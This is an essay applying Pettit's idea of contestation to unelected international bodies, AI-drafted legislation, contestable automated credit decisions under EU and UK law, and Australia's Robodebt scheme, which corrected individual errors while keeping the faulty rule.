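Dependence on a proposer can also make the reversion point worse. Suppose a city buys its road plans from one firm. At first the city's own engineers can draw up a plan in a month, so refusing the firm's plan leaves the city at 4. Some of the engineers retire and nobody replaces them, so refusing now leaves it at 1. After ten years, nobody at city hall can plan a road, the old surveys are in the firm's software, and refusing would leave the city at −2. Over that time the firm's plans have moved from 6 to 9 to 10, and the council has voted for each one.

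### Bodies that nobody elects

Pettit's strongest case for control without elections concerns international bodies, such as the United Nations, the European Commission and the organisations that regulate trade and finance. His 2002 paper makes three claims about them.

He argues first that elections matter less in international bodies than in a state. Within a state, elections are his means of making politicians look for good policies and keep to them, and of stopping a clique from taking over. In international bodies, governments look for good policies themselves, because they set these bodies up for mutual benefit and have reason to monitor them. Officials serve limited terms, which makes it hard for a clique to entrench itself.

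Pettit then argues that contestation can work at least as well with international bodies as within a state. The governments that create such a body can define its task, require it to make decisions openly, and shape the forums that hear complaints. Because they are few and powerful, they can do this more easily than citizens can with their own state. Campaign groups can also join forces across borders. In the European Union, both the Council of Ministers and the elected Parliament can reject what the unelected Commission proposes. Pettit's argument depends on no country or group of countries dominating the body.

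Finally, Pettit claims that unelected bodies can make national governments more democratic. Until the mid-1990s Tasmania kept laws that discriminated against homosexuals, apparently with majority support. Australia had signed a United Nations convention that prohibited such discrimination, which gave the federal government the legal power to overrule Tasmania. Pettit borrows the phrase "paradox of sovereignty" from John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, who observe that citizens sometimes gain power when their parliaments lose it.

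The argument about contestation is plausible largely because the parties contesting decisions are states. A state has its own lawyers, diplomats and experts, who can read a proposal closely and write a different one. It already had laws and officials when the international body was created, so it can refuse to join and carry on much as before. In the model's terms, it can amend proposals, and its reversion point is close to its ideal. A fishing crew that has lost part of its catch to an international quota has neither advantage. Unless a campaign group or a court takes up its case, it needs its government to object on its behalf.

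Pettit observes that once governments have joined these bodies, the losses from leaving become so great that it is no longer feasible. He makes this point against people who think that a right to leave would satisfy the electoral idea of democracy, but it is a problem for his own idea too. After twenty years of membership, even a government's power to refuse may protect it much less than on the day it signed. The government then depends more on its power to amend the rules and to appoint the people who apply them.

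Elections also matter more to the argument than they first seem to. Pettit expects governments to champion their citizens because parliaments and the press at home can call them to account. In the Tasmanian case, the federal government that could use the convention was elected. So his international bodies answer to authors who face voters, and we can learn little from them about a proposer that has no such authors.

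The same is true of the bodies inside a state that Pettit wants to keep away from politicians. *Depoliticizing Democracy* describes parliament as having "hands-off control" over an electoral commission. The commission draws the boundaries, but it has to justify its maps by strict guidelines that all sides have had to accept. Parliament delegates the authorship, but it has written the terms and can change them. If the guidelines allow only policies from 4 to 6, a commission that would like 10 can't go beyond 6, however bad it would be to have no map at all. A narrow brief can therefore protect people even if they can't easily refuse or amend the commission's proposals.

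A central bank is harder to control with a veto. Pettit supports having one because voters care so much about interest rates that politicians would struggle to take a long view. But an instruction to keep prices stable leaves room for several different rates. A rate also takes effect at once, and a family that lost its house because of a bad one can't get it back on appeal. Parliament could take the power away, but doing so in a crisis might frighten lenders and do more damage than the rate did. Parliament controls the bank mostly through its mandate, its appointments and its duty to explain itself. That may be enough for a body with one job whose results appear in the inflation figures every month, but it would not be enough for a body that wrote laws on every subject.

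(Some of the bodies he proposes would only edit. One would review government spending that benefits marginal constituencies, and could refuse to approve it. There the elected politicians would write the proposals and the unelected body would have the veto.)

### When AI writes the draft

An AI that drafts laws could play the school board's role without wanting anything. Its drafts might tend towards 10 because of the text it learned from, its maker's instructions, or the way a lobbyist worded the request.

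Optimists expect AI to make rival proposals easy to write. If anyone can produce a competent bill in an afternoon, the opposition, a single legislator or a tenants' union can offer an alternative. Factions are already building their own tools. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes one that a group of House Republicans used for a proposal of $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. It generates text that complies with a Senate rule, so that the plan could pass by a simple majority.

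So far, though, Congress is short of people who can check a draft. The House Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into legal text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that staff and outside groups now send the office bills written with Claude and ChatGPT. One anonymous person who has advised the office estimates that its lawyers spend longer fixing these bills than they would writing them from scratch. The head of the office had already told Congress that outside text, whether written by a person or a computer, takes much longer to check. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the last Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. Since the Congress that began in 2019, its number of lawyers has grown by 59%, but their average experience has fallen by 22%. TaxProf Blog's *AI slop floods legislative counsel after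 decades of declining congressional capacity* (2026) describes the problem as part of a decades-long loss of expertise in Congress.

The power to amend restores 5 only if amending is easy. Romer and Rosenthal don't consider how much trouble amending is, but we can add that to the model. If it is as much trouble to the people as two steps on the line, the proposer can offer 7 and they will accept it. If it is as much trouble as four steps, and the reversion point is 1, the proposer can get 9, as if the people had no power to amend.

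Amending also requires somebody to notice what is wrong. The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude* gives an example from the same Politico report. A bill that defines a "state" as one of the fifty states shuts the District of Columbia and Native American reservations out of a federal programme, and a busy legislator could easily vote for it without realising this. Nobody had yet identified a fully AI-written bill among those either chamber had voted on, but members tired of waiting for the lawyers may start introducing AI drafts without them.

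The evidence on whether AI could do the checking too is mixed. In June 2026 the director of the Congressional Research Service said it had tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the summaries they wrote met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. The tests ran over two years, so some of the models are probably well behind current ones, and the director wanted money for better ones. A British tool has had more success with a simpler job. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports the government's claim that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, though experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

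Faster drafting worsens the shortage of people to check the drafts. The United Arab Emirates estimates that AI could speed up lawmaking by 70%, according to IE University's *AI to draft legislation?*. According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, the US Transportation Department plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini, and an official describing the plan wanted rules that were "good enough" and spoke of "flooding the zone". People with the power to veto any of these rules may be unable to read them all.

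### Who says what refusal would cost?

Kazakhstan's parliament has been more careful. In November 2026 it presented a bill on children's online safety drafted with its own AI system, AI-Quryltai. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that the bill contains more than 120 amendments, and that the deputies and invited lawyers reviewed and refined everything the system generated. The bill then went to the government for review. Parliament's role here seems much closer to a power to amend than to a bare veto.

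But drafting is only one of the jobs planned for the system, which is still in testing. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*, it would also analyse citizens' complaints to find problems, screen bills for legal conflicts and corruption risks, estimate their effects, and monitor how the laws work afterwards. The same system would then supply both the proposal and the forecast of what will happen without it. Deputies who believe the reversion point is −2 when it is really 4 will accept a 10 that they should have refused. Even an honest error in the forecast could cause this if it favoured the draft.

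Officials usually answer such worries by dividing the work between AI and people. The Kazakh deputy in charge says that AI doesn't determine the substance of policy. The paper abstract in *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) separates gathering and organising knowledge from legislative judgement. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, has told members that AI may help them draft amendments but that they remain personally responsible for every decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

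These rules are sensible, but they don't settle how much control the legislators have. Tasks that look like gathering knowledge or drafting can affect the outcome. A forecast of what happens without a law can decide the vote, and the definition of a "state" decides who gets the money. A member offered only 1 and 9 will still choose 9, even if they take full responsibility for the choice.

### Budgets

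Budgets come with a deadline, and refusing one can do serious harm. Oregon dealt with this by letting last year's spending continue. A legislature with the same rule could reject an AI's budget without closing the schools. But programmes that are already too big would stay that way, like the policy stuck at 7, unless somebody other than the AI could propose cuts.

In the 1970s Congress considered making agencies justify federal programmes from zero every few years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this apparently stricter safeguard could strengthen an agency whose work nobody was willing to lose, because rejecting its proposal would leave nothing in its place. The same would apply to a rule that every AI-drafted law expires unless the legislature renews it. Such a rule is harmless for a law on hedge heights, but it would be better for a pension law to revert to its previous version.

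A proposer may have even more power if it can make repeated proposals. Suppose an AI drafts budgets for a ministry that wants as much money as possible for itself, and a budget passes if two of three regions gain from it.

| | Region A | Region B | Region C | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| **After one vote** | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 |
| **After two votes** | 0 | 32 | 1 | 67 |
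| **After three votes** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 |

Two regions gain a little each time, and after three votes the ministry has nearly everything. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models voters who look ahead, and the proposer still gets its favourite outcome wherever it starts. This result depends on there being many ways to rearrange a policy. It wouldn't hold on the line, where people at 9 would refuse to go any closer to 10. In some other models, voters protect one another's shares, and the proposer would be better off if it couldn't make another proposal. Still, an AI can redraft a budget in minutes, so a legislature would be wise to limit the number of attempts.

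### What the standard would allow

Pettit's standard would allow AI to do a good deal, under conditions that depend on the job. It doesn't require a human to write every clause.

| What the AI does | Allowed? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finds conflicting laws and checks citations | Yes | Staff can check its work and regularly do |
| Drafts a bill that legislators have asked for | Yes | They know AI drafted it, have the time and staff to amend it, and keep a tolerable law if they reject it |
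| Writes detailed rules under a narrow brief | Yes, as a delegate | The legislature writes the brief and can withdraw it, somebody answers publicly for the rules, and people can challenge them |
| Proposes a whole budget | Only with rivals | Last year's budget continues if the legislature rejects it, others can propose budgets, and someone independent estimates the cost of refusal |
| Decides which problems get a law, while people can only reject its drafts | No | None would be enough |

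Few of these conditions will come about by themselves. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, which looks mainly at the United States, found no regulations that limit the use of AI to write laws. Even telling legislators that AI wrote the bill they are voting on is not yet routine. The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a bill before its members learned that ChatGPT had written it. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* approves of this use of AI but argues that the councillor who introduced the bill should have told his colleagues before they voted.

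An AI that controlled the whole agenda would fail the standard even if every draft were excellent, because tenants with broken heaters could not use a veto to get a heating law that the AI never drafted.

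## What makes an automated decision contestable

Legislators can at least read an AI-drafted bill and vote it down, but nobody votes on the decisions that software makes about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. If one of these decisions is wrong, the person affected usually has to challenge it herself.

Suppose Nadia, a self-employed plumber, asks her bank for 10,000 to buy a van. A credit agency's model estimates the probability that she will repay. On a loan like this, the bank earns 600 if the borrower repays and loses 5,400 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even when the probability of repayment is 0.90, and its software refuses everyone who scores lower. Nadia scores 0.84. She would have scored 0.93, but the agency confused her with another woman of the same name and added that woman's court judgment for debt to Nadia's file.

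### What the bank could offer her

The bank could explain its decision to Nadia, for example by saying that a court judgment lowered her score, but the explanation wouldn't oblige it to do anything. A bank that explained every refusal perfectly and never reversed one would be transparent, but its customers would still have no control over its decisions.

The bank could also offer recourse, which in computer science means advice on how to get a better result next time, though lawyers use the word more widely. It might tell Nadia to ask for 4,000 or to apply again in three years. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call recourse forward-looking because it helps someone change a future decision, whereas contesting aims to change a past one. Recourse also assumes that the refusal was correct. Nadia was refused because of somebody else's debt,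 so if she waits as advised, the error will leave her without her van for three years.

A human review, in which an employee looks at the application again, helps only if the employee can find the mistake and act on it. An employee who sees the same file and score will probably reach the same answer. To contest a decision, Nadia needs an addressee, someone who can answer her request for reasons and change the decision.

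For Nadia to contest the refusal, she has to claim that it was wrong, and the bank has to change its decision if she is right. An explanation can help her see what to dispute, and a reviewer can hear her case, but she could have both and still be unable to get the refusal reversed.

Scholars disagree about how much contestability covers. *Contestable AI by design* (Alfrink et al., 2023) treats it as a broad protection against fallible, unaccountable and unjust decisions, which depends on people being able to get a human to intervene. Huang and Grote define it more narrowly, as information that someone can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. They treat whether the model should be used at all as a separate question of "justification", which they think experts should answer. The narrow definition is easier to test, but it leaves out people's control over the rule behind a decision,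 which matters to Pettit. People who could contest only their own results would have little control over that rule.

### Seven conditions

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Pettit among others and asks for challenges that people can easily bring, a second look by an impartial body, and remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. If we add a fair burden of proof, which Abiri doesn't discuss, this comes to seven conditions that an investigator could check one by one:

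1. Nadia gets notice that there was a decision, that software made it, and that she can challenge it.
2. She gets reasons in terms that she can dispute.
3. She has the right to bring a challenge and can afford to.
4. She has to prove only what she could reasonably be expected to know.
5. A forum independent of the bank and the agency can hear her case.
6. If she wins, she gets a remedy in time for it to be useful.
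7. If her case reveals a fault that affects other people, someone corrects the rule as well.

Notice could fail at the start. If the bank writes that it "can't offer a loan at this time", Nadia may assume that she earns too little. If it uses the agency's scores to choose who sees its loan offers, she may never learn that it made a decision about her.

To contest an automated decision, the person affected needs reasons specific enough to be checked and shown false. Neither "Your score was too low" nor a list of five thousand model weights gives them anything to dispute. If the reason is "A court judgment of March 2023 for 2,100 lowered your score", they can check the date and the amount.

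Access depends on what the loan is worth to her. Like the tenant with the broken heater, she will sensibly give up if a challenge would cost more than she could gain, even if her case is perfect. She also needs to know whom to challenge. The bank may send her to the agency that produced the score, and the agency may send her back because the bank made the decision.

The burden of proof is easy to overlook. Nadia can show her date of birth and her address, but she can't show how the agency matched a judgment to her file. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. This suggests a fair way to divide the burden. Nadia should have to give a serious reason for doubt, and then the agency, which holds the records, should have to show that the judgment is hers.

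If a bank's complaints team rejects a customer's case, the customer needs to be able to take it to an outside body. Abiri argues that the company must not decide which cases that body can hear, and that reviewers must have guaranteed access to the information they need, including material about the model. An ombudsman who could see only the score would have to rely on the scoring agency's account of everything else.

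Abiri also wants short, published time limits, and a rule that silence doesn't count as a refusal. Even a quick reversal by the bank might not be enough for Nadia, since the agency may have sold the same false record to every other lender in town.

Institutions have most reason to resist the last condition. Suppose the agency matches judgments to files by name alone and has wrongly added them to 1,000 people's files. If 50 of them complain and each correction costs the agency 40, it spends 2,000, while a better matching system would cost 100,000. The agency will save money by apologising to Nadia and changing nothing else, and the other 950 people will still be refused. Australia's government behaved in the same way in the Robodebt scheme, when it lost individual cases but kept the policy. People could also appeal in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but for years the courts upheld the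 rule that was ruining them.

The first six conditions fit the earlier model of reserve strength. Notice and reasons affect whether Nadia spots an error, access affects whether she is willing to act, and the burden of proof, the forum and the remedy affect whether she succeeds. The model multiplies these chances, so an excellent explanation can't make up for a forum that never rules against the bank. The seventh condition raises the agency's potential loss from a successful challenge, which gives it a reason to be careful with people who never complain.

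Abiri mainly asks whether people accept the power of AI systems as rightful, which is different from whether they control it. A polite, prompt appeals process might persuade people to accept decisions that it rarely changes. Abiri warns that appeals without real consequences teach the public that "process" is a performance.

### What would count as evidence

Even with all seven conditions in place, Nadia needs grounds for her challenge. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* what evidence should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to change its decision.

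They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. In the first, the bank refuses someone who would have repaid. The bank can't avoid all such mistakes, because it can only estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from what it knows and refuse those below its threshold. In the second, the bank refuses someone whom correct information would have put above the threshold. If 100 applicants each have a true 0.84 chance of repaying and the threshold is higher, the bank will refuse all 100 without making a mistake of the second kind, even though about 84 of them would have repaid.

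The usual tool for explaining refusals is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have led to a different result, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned 200 more a month". Many researchers have hoped that such explanations would help people contest decisions. A trivial difference between Nadia and someone who got the loan looks like a good argument against her refusal.

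Freiesleben and colleagues show why knowing what would have changed a decision often isn't enough to contest it. In their example, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and equals her true chance of repaying. The bank should lend to everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model lends to people between about 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26, and complains that so small a difference shouldn't matter. She has found a mistake, but the mistake is that the bank lends to people at 0.26. The bank was right to refuse her because her chance of repaying is below 0.5.

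They prove similar results for two other popular methods. LIME estimates which features push the score up or down for people similar to the applicant, and Anchors looks for a few features that are enough to determine the result. When either method's explanation clashes with common sense, it shows at most that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant. Since most models are wrong about some people, this is weak evidence about her own case.

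Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals when the complaint is discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to demand a review. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical complaints aside and ask what would justify overturning a decision. But it is hard to ensure that people receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a Black woman who would still have failed as a white woman or as a Black man, but would have passed as a white man. Ruling this out requires testing combinations of features as well as single ones, which means seven changes for three yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten.

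Companies can also choose which counterfactuals to disclose. The bank might truthfully tell Nadia that she would have qualified if she had earned 300 more a month, and she would never hear about the judgment. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for the applicant's debts. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to mention debt. It would be much simpler to show the applicant the file and ask if it was correct.

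That is the first of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. If Nadia proves that the judgment isn't hers and that her correct file would score 0.93, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To prove this, she needs to see her data and try other values in the model.

They also recommend letting people submit evidence that the model ignores. Suppose another applicant, Omar, has a correct file and has just signed a two-year contract with a hospital, but the form has no box for contracts. A sensible loan officer would consider the contract. Software can't unless somebody has designed it to, so in practice Omar will have to negotiate with a person and explain how much the contract matters.

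Their remaining suggestion relies on the fact that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, because training involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the agency trains 20 such models, of which 14 would refuse Omar and six would accept him. If he should be accepted, 70% of the models are wrong about him, and if he should be refused, 30% are wrong. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about Omar.

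Disagreement like this does not seem enough to justify a reversal, though Freiesleben and colleagues think it can be. If refusing Omar was the right answer, then the six models that would have accepted him are the faulty ones, and his refusal stands. He has shown that his result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for someone to look at his case properly. The role of luck also matters for Pettit's tough-luck test, which a random decision fails even if it happens to be correct.

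Both papers want people to be able to ask the model their own questions. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or learn private facts about others. They would also provide case workers, since most people don't know what to ask. This would be expensive, and banks would object that they never had to do as much for a loan officer's hunch. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't give people the means to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them.

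### What the law gives her

Nadia's legal rights depend on where she lives. The table compares two European Union laws with the United Kingdom's recent reform.

| | GDPR Article 22, with the court rulings | AI Act Articles 14 and 86 | UK reform of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Yes | No, though Article 26 requires it | Yes |
| **Reasons** | Yes, enough to challenge the decision | Yes, on request | "Information" about the decision |
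| **Access** | A right to contest, with little on cost or time | No right to contest | A right to contest, with little on cost or time |
| **Burden of proof** | The company must be able to show that its data are accurate | Nothing | As under the GDPR |
| **Independent forum** | Regulators and courts, on data protection law | Nothing | As under the GDPR |
| **Remedy** | Human intervention and corrected data, but no guaranteed new result | Human overseers must be able to override the system | As under the GDPR |
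| **Correction of the rule** | A regulator may order changes | Nothing she can set in motion | As under the GDPR |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to get a human to intervene, to express their point of view, and "to contest the decision".

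The article contains only those four words on the subject. The American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban called the right "barely articulated" in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), as Freiesleben and colleagues note. Kaminski and Urban classified ways of settling disputes by how precisely they set out the procedure and whether they also give the challenger substantive rights. Article 22(3) provides little procedural detail and few substantive rights. It sets no deadline and doesn't establish who has to prove what.

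If a law authorises the automated decision, as it may for taxes or benefits, Article 22(3) doesn't apply, and that law must contain its own "suitable measures" to protect people. A recital, a passage that guides how courts read the legislation, includes a right to challenge the decision among these measures. But the article itself spells out the right for banks and phone companies and leaves it to legislators when the state is deciding. Republican theorists would want the right to be worded most clearly where the state's power is at stake.

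Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have made the right more useful. The first, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The German court saw that she could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would owe her none if it hadn't made the decision, and the lender didn't have the information to give one.

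*To Score Is to Decide*, a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by Michalsons. So Nadia could hold the agency to Article 22 instead of asking the bank for reasons it doesn't have. But lenders can still argue about how strongly they rely on a score.

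In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, yet her score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She could learn only that the agency's method gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the agency's account.

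The Court ruled that the agency must explain, in an intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz-notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It doesn't have to include the algorithm. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court can examine them in closed proceedings, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

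This goes a long way towards securing reasons, but the Court made the worrying suggestion that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Nadia could receive a true and intelligible counterfactual of this kind and still not find out about the judgment. She would do better to use her separate right to a copy of her data.

The two cases also show how slow the process is. The German woman complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court ruled in December 2023. In the Austrian case, a national court found in the woman's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce its decision when the Court ruled more than five years later. Both disputes were about information, and neither ruling decided whether the woman should have got the loan or the phone.

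The EU's AI Act adds little to Nadia's ability to contest the decision. It classes credit scoring as high-risk, and Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand, disregard and override the output. This could give Nadia a reviewer with the power to change the result, but the article gives her no right to make the reviewer use it. Article 86 lets her ask the bank to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is wider than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions people make with the help of AI, but it gives her no right to contest what she learns.

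She will also have to wait, because the EU's Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 now applies to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in another part of the Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so companies can argue that nobody can use it until the high-risk rules take effect.

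The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The new rules, in force since February 2026, drop the general ban on significant fully automated decisions, except when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. But anyone subject to a significant fully automated decision must receive information about it and be able to comment, get human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply whichever exception a company or public body relies on, so the right to contest government decisions is more explicit than in the EU.

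The UK has weakened the protection in other ways. Companies can automate more decisions without asking for consent, and British courts don't have to follow the Court's 2025 ruling on explanations. The safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The government can therefore help decide which of its own decisions people may contest under these rules.

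None of these laws gives Nadia a direct way to make the agency stop matching judgments by name. A regulator could order it to stop, but she can't make the regulator investigate the other 999 files. Her best chance is probably a consumer group. Under the GDPR, a non-profit organisation can complain on her behalf, and each country decides whether such a group can also act without being asked. A group with fifty cases like hers could show that the fault was in the matching rule, which Nadia could only suspect from her own file.

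## Robodebt: tribunal rulings that did not change the policy

In 2015, Australia's government began an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it suspected people had received in error. People could appeal to an independent tribunal, and most of those whose cases depended on the scheme's central calculation won. Like the credit agency in Nadia's case, the government corrected individual mistakes but kept the rule that caused them, using the calculation until November 2019.

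We know in unusual detail how this happened because a new government set up a public inquiry in 2022, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

### A debt made from an average

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme relied on tax records, which show what an employer paid over a longer period, often a year. It divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

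Suppose Mia has no work from July to December and receives 500 a fortnight in benefit. In January she finds a job, stops claiming, and earns 2,000 a fortnight until the tax year ends in June. Each half of the year has 13 fortnights, so she earns 26,000. Her employer never fills in the date she started, so the tax record covers the whole year. Real benefit rates are more complicated, but suppose she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above 100 a fortnight.

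| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | 0 | 2,000 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | 500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on her averaged earnings | 50 | None claimed |

Mia received the correct amount, but the scheme calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850. A 10% penalty for failing to report her income raises the debt to $6,435.

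Averaging works for somebody who earns the same every fortnight. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, explains that officials had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Many people claim benefits because their income isn't steady. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of the averaged debts were different.

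Mia could escape the debt by proving when she had earned the money. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would have looked at her file and could have used legal powers to get records from her employer. Under Robodebt, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department gave her a figure for her gross income and left her to contradict it. The figure might be five years old, and nobody had told her at the time to keep her payslips.

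The burden of proof, one of the seven conditions in Nadia's case, was therefore wrongly placed on Mia, who could only ask the employer for records that the department could demand.

The scheme also treated silence as evidence, so if Mia didn't reply, the department used her average income. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond to the department's attempts to contact them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that disadvantage, disability and distress stopped some people from answering.

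### The advice of 2014

The first challenge came from inside the government, before it sent out any of these debts. Human Services needed the agreement of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law. In 2014 Social Services' lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging a year's income might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 an official repeated the warning to a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, who later agreed that the warning was "unequivocal".

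Human Services could have asked ministers to change the law. Instead, according to the Attorney-General's Department, Human Services officials removed the references to "smoothing" and "averaging" from the proposal. This got round Social Services' objection to averaging, though Human Services kept the method. The version that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 promised no change in how the government assessed income, which the Royal Commission concluded was likely to mislead any minister who didn't know the history.

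### Winning at the tribunal

From 2016, people began to win challenges to their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could look at a decision afresh and replace it. The most important ruling came on 8 March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that an average gave too little evidence to calculate a debt and that using it in this way was unlawful. It was the first of five such rulings he made, according to a speech by the minister Bill Shorten in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

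If Mia had won a case like this, her debt would have been cancelled. But the tribunal decided only the case in front of it, so the department could send the same kind of demand to her neighbour the next day, or send Mia another one for a different year.

The department neither appealed, which would have let a higher court settle the law, nor accepted the ruling and stopped averaging. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its appeals branch, agreed at the Royal Commission that the failure to appeal was an admission that Carney was right. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she admitted she had never read his ruling.

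In May 2017 Bundy sent the department's chief counsel a summary of tribunal cases that included Carney's ruling and stated that there were no grounds for appeal. If the department had no grounds to appeal against Carney's reasoning, it had no good defence of the other debts that rested on the same calculation.

In early 2018 the department's new secretary, Renée Leon, heard about one of Carney's decisions and asked, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel replied that the department had not, because it had relied on the information it had at the time. This reply treated a ruling about the method as if it concerned only one person who had sent her payslips late.

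Shorten told Parliament that the Royal Commission had counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives the figure as 431. The commission published a corrected edition four days after the first, which may explain the difference. The newspaper also reports 114 cases in which the tribunal accepted averaging, so on either count the department lost about four out of five of these cases.

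The 114 cases give some support to the department's defence, since tribunal members disagreed and one member's ruling didn't bind the next. But the commissioner found that these decisions, unlike Carney's, had not dealt with the legal question. And if members were reaching opposite results about the same method, the department had more reason to take the question to a court.

Once Mia had won, she had no reason to appeal. The department did, but an appeal would have risked the whole scheme to save one debt. So the cases it lost ended at the tribunal's first tier, which didn't publish its social security decisions. Mia's neighbour couldn't cite her win, and a lawyer advising him might never have heard of it.

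Publicity eventually made some difference. In April 2018 Carney published an article about the scheme, which strengthened the doubts of Kristin Lumley, an official at Social Services. Her first request for outside legal advice failed, but that July a more senior colleague agreed to seek it. The law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice in August that the method was unlawful, but the department did not have it finalised.

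Losing these cases also cost the department little. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each. If the 424 debts were of about that size, losing all those cases cost around A$830,000, or about 1/900 of the eventual refunds. As the earlier model of reserve strength predicts, the prospect of correction didn't deter the department. Yet someone who knew only that the tribunal rejected averaging in four out of five cases might have concluded that contestation was working very well.

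### What the Ombudsman received

An ombudsman looks better suited to this problem than a tribunal because it can investigate a rule without waiting for an appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017, but it can only recommend changes.

Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. Two days later the department asked one of the lawyers who had written it for a new opinion. This time she advised that officials could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. In February the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging, and Social Services sent the new opinion but withheld the 2014 advice.

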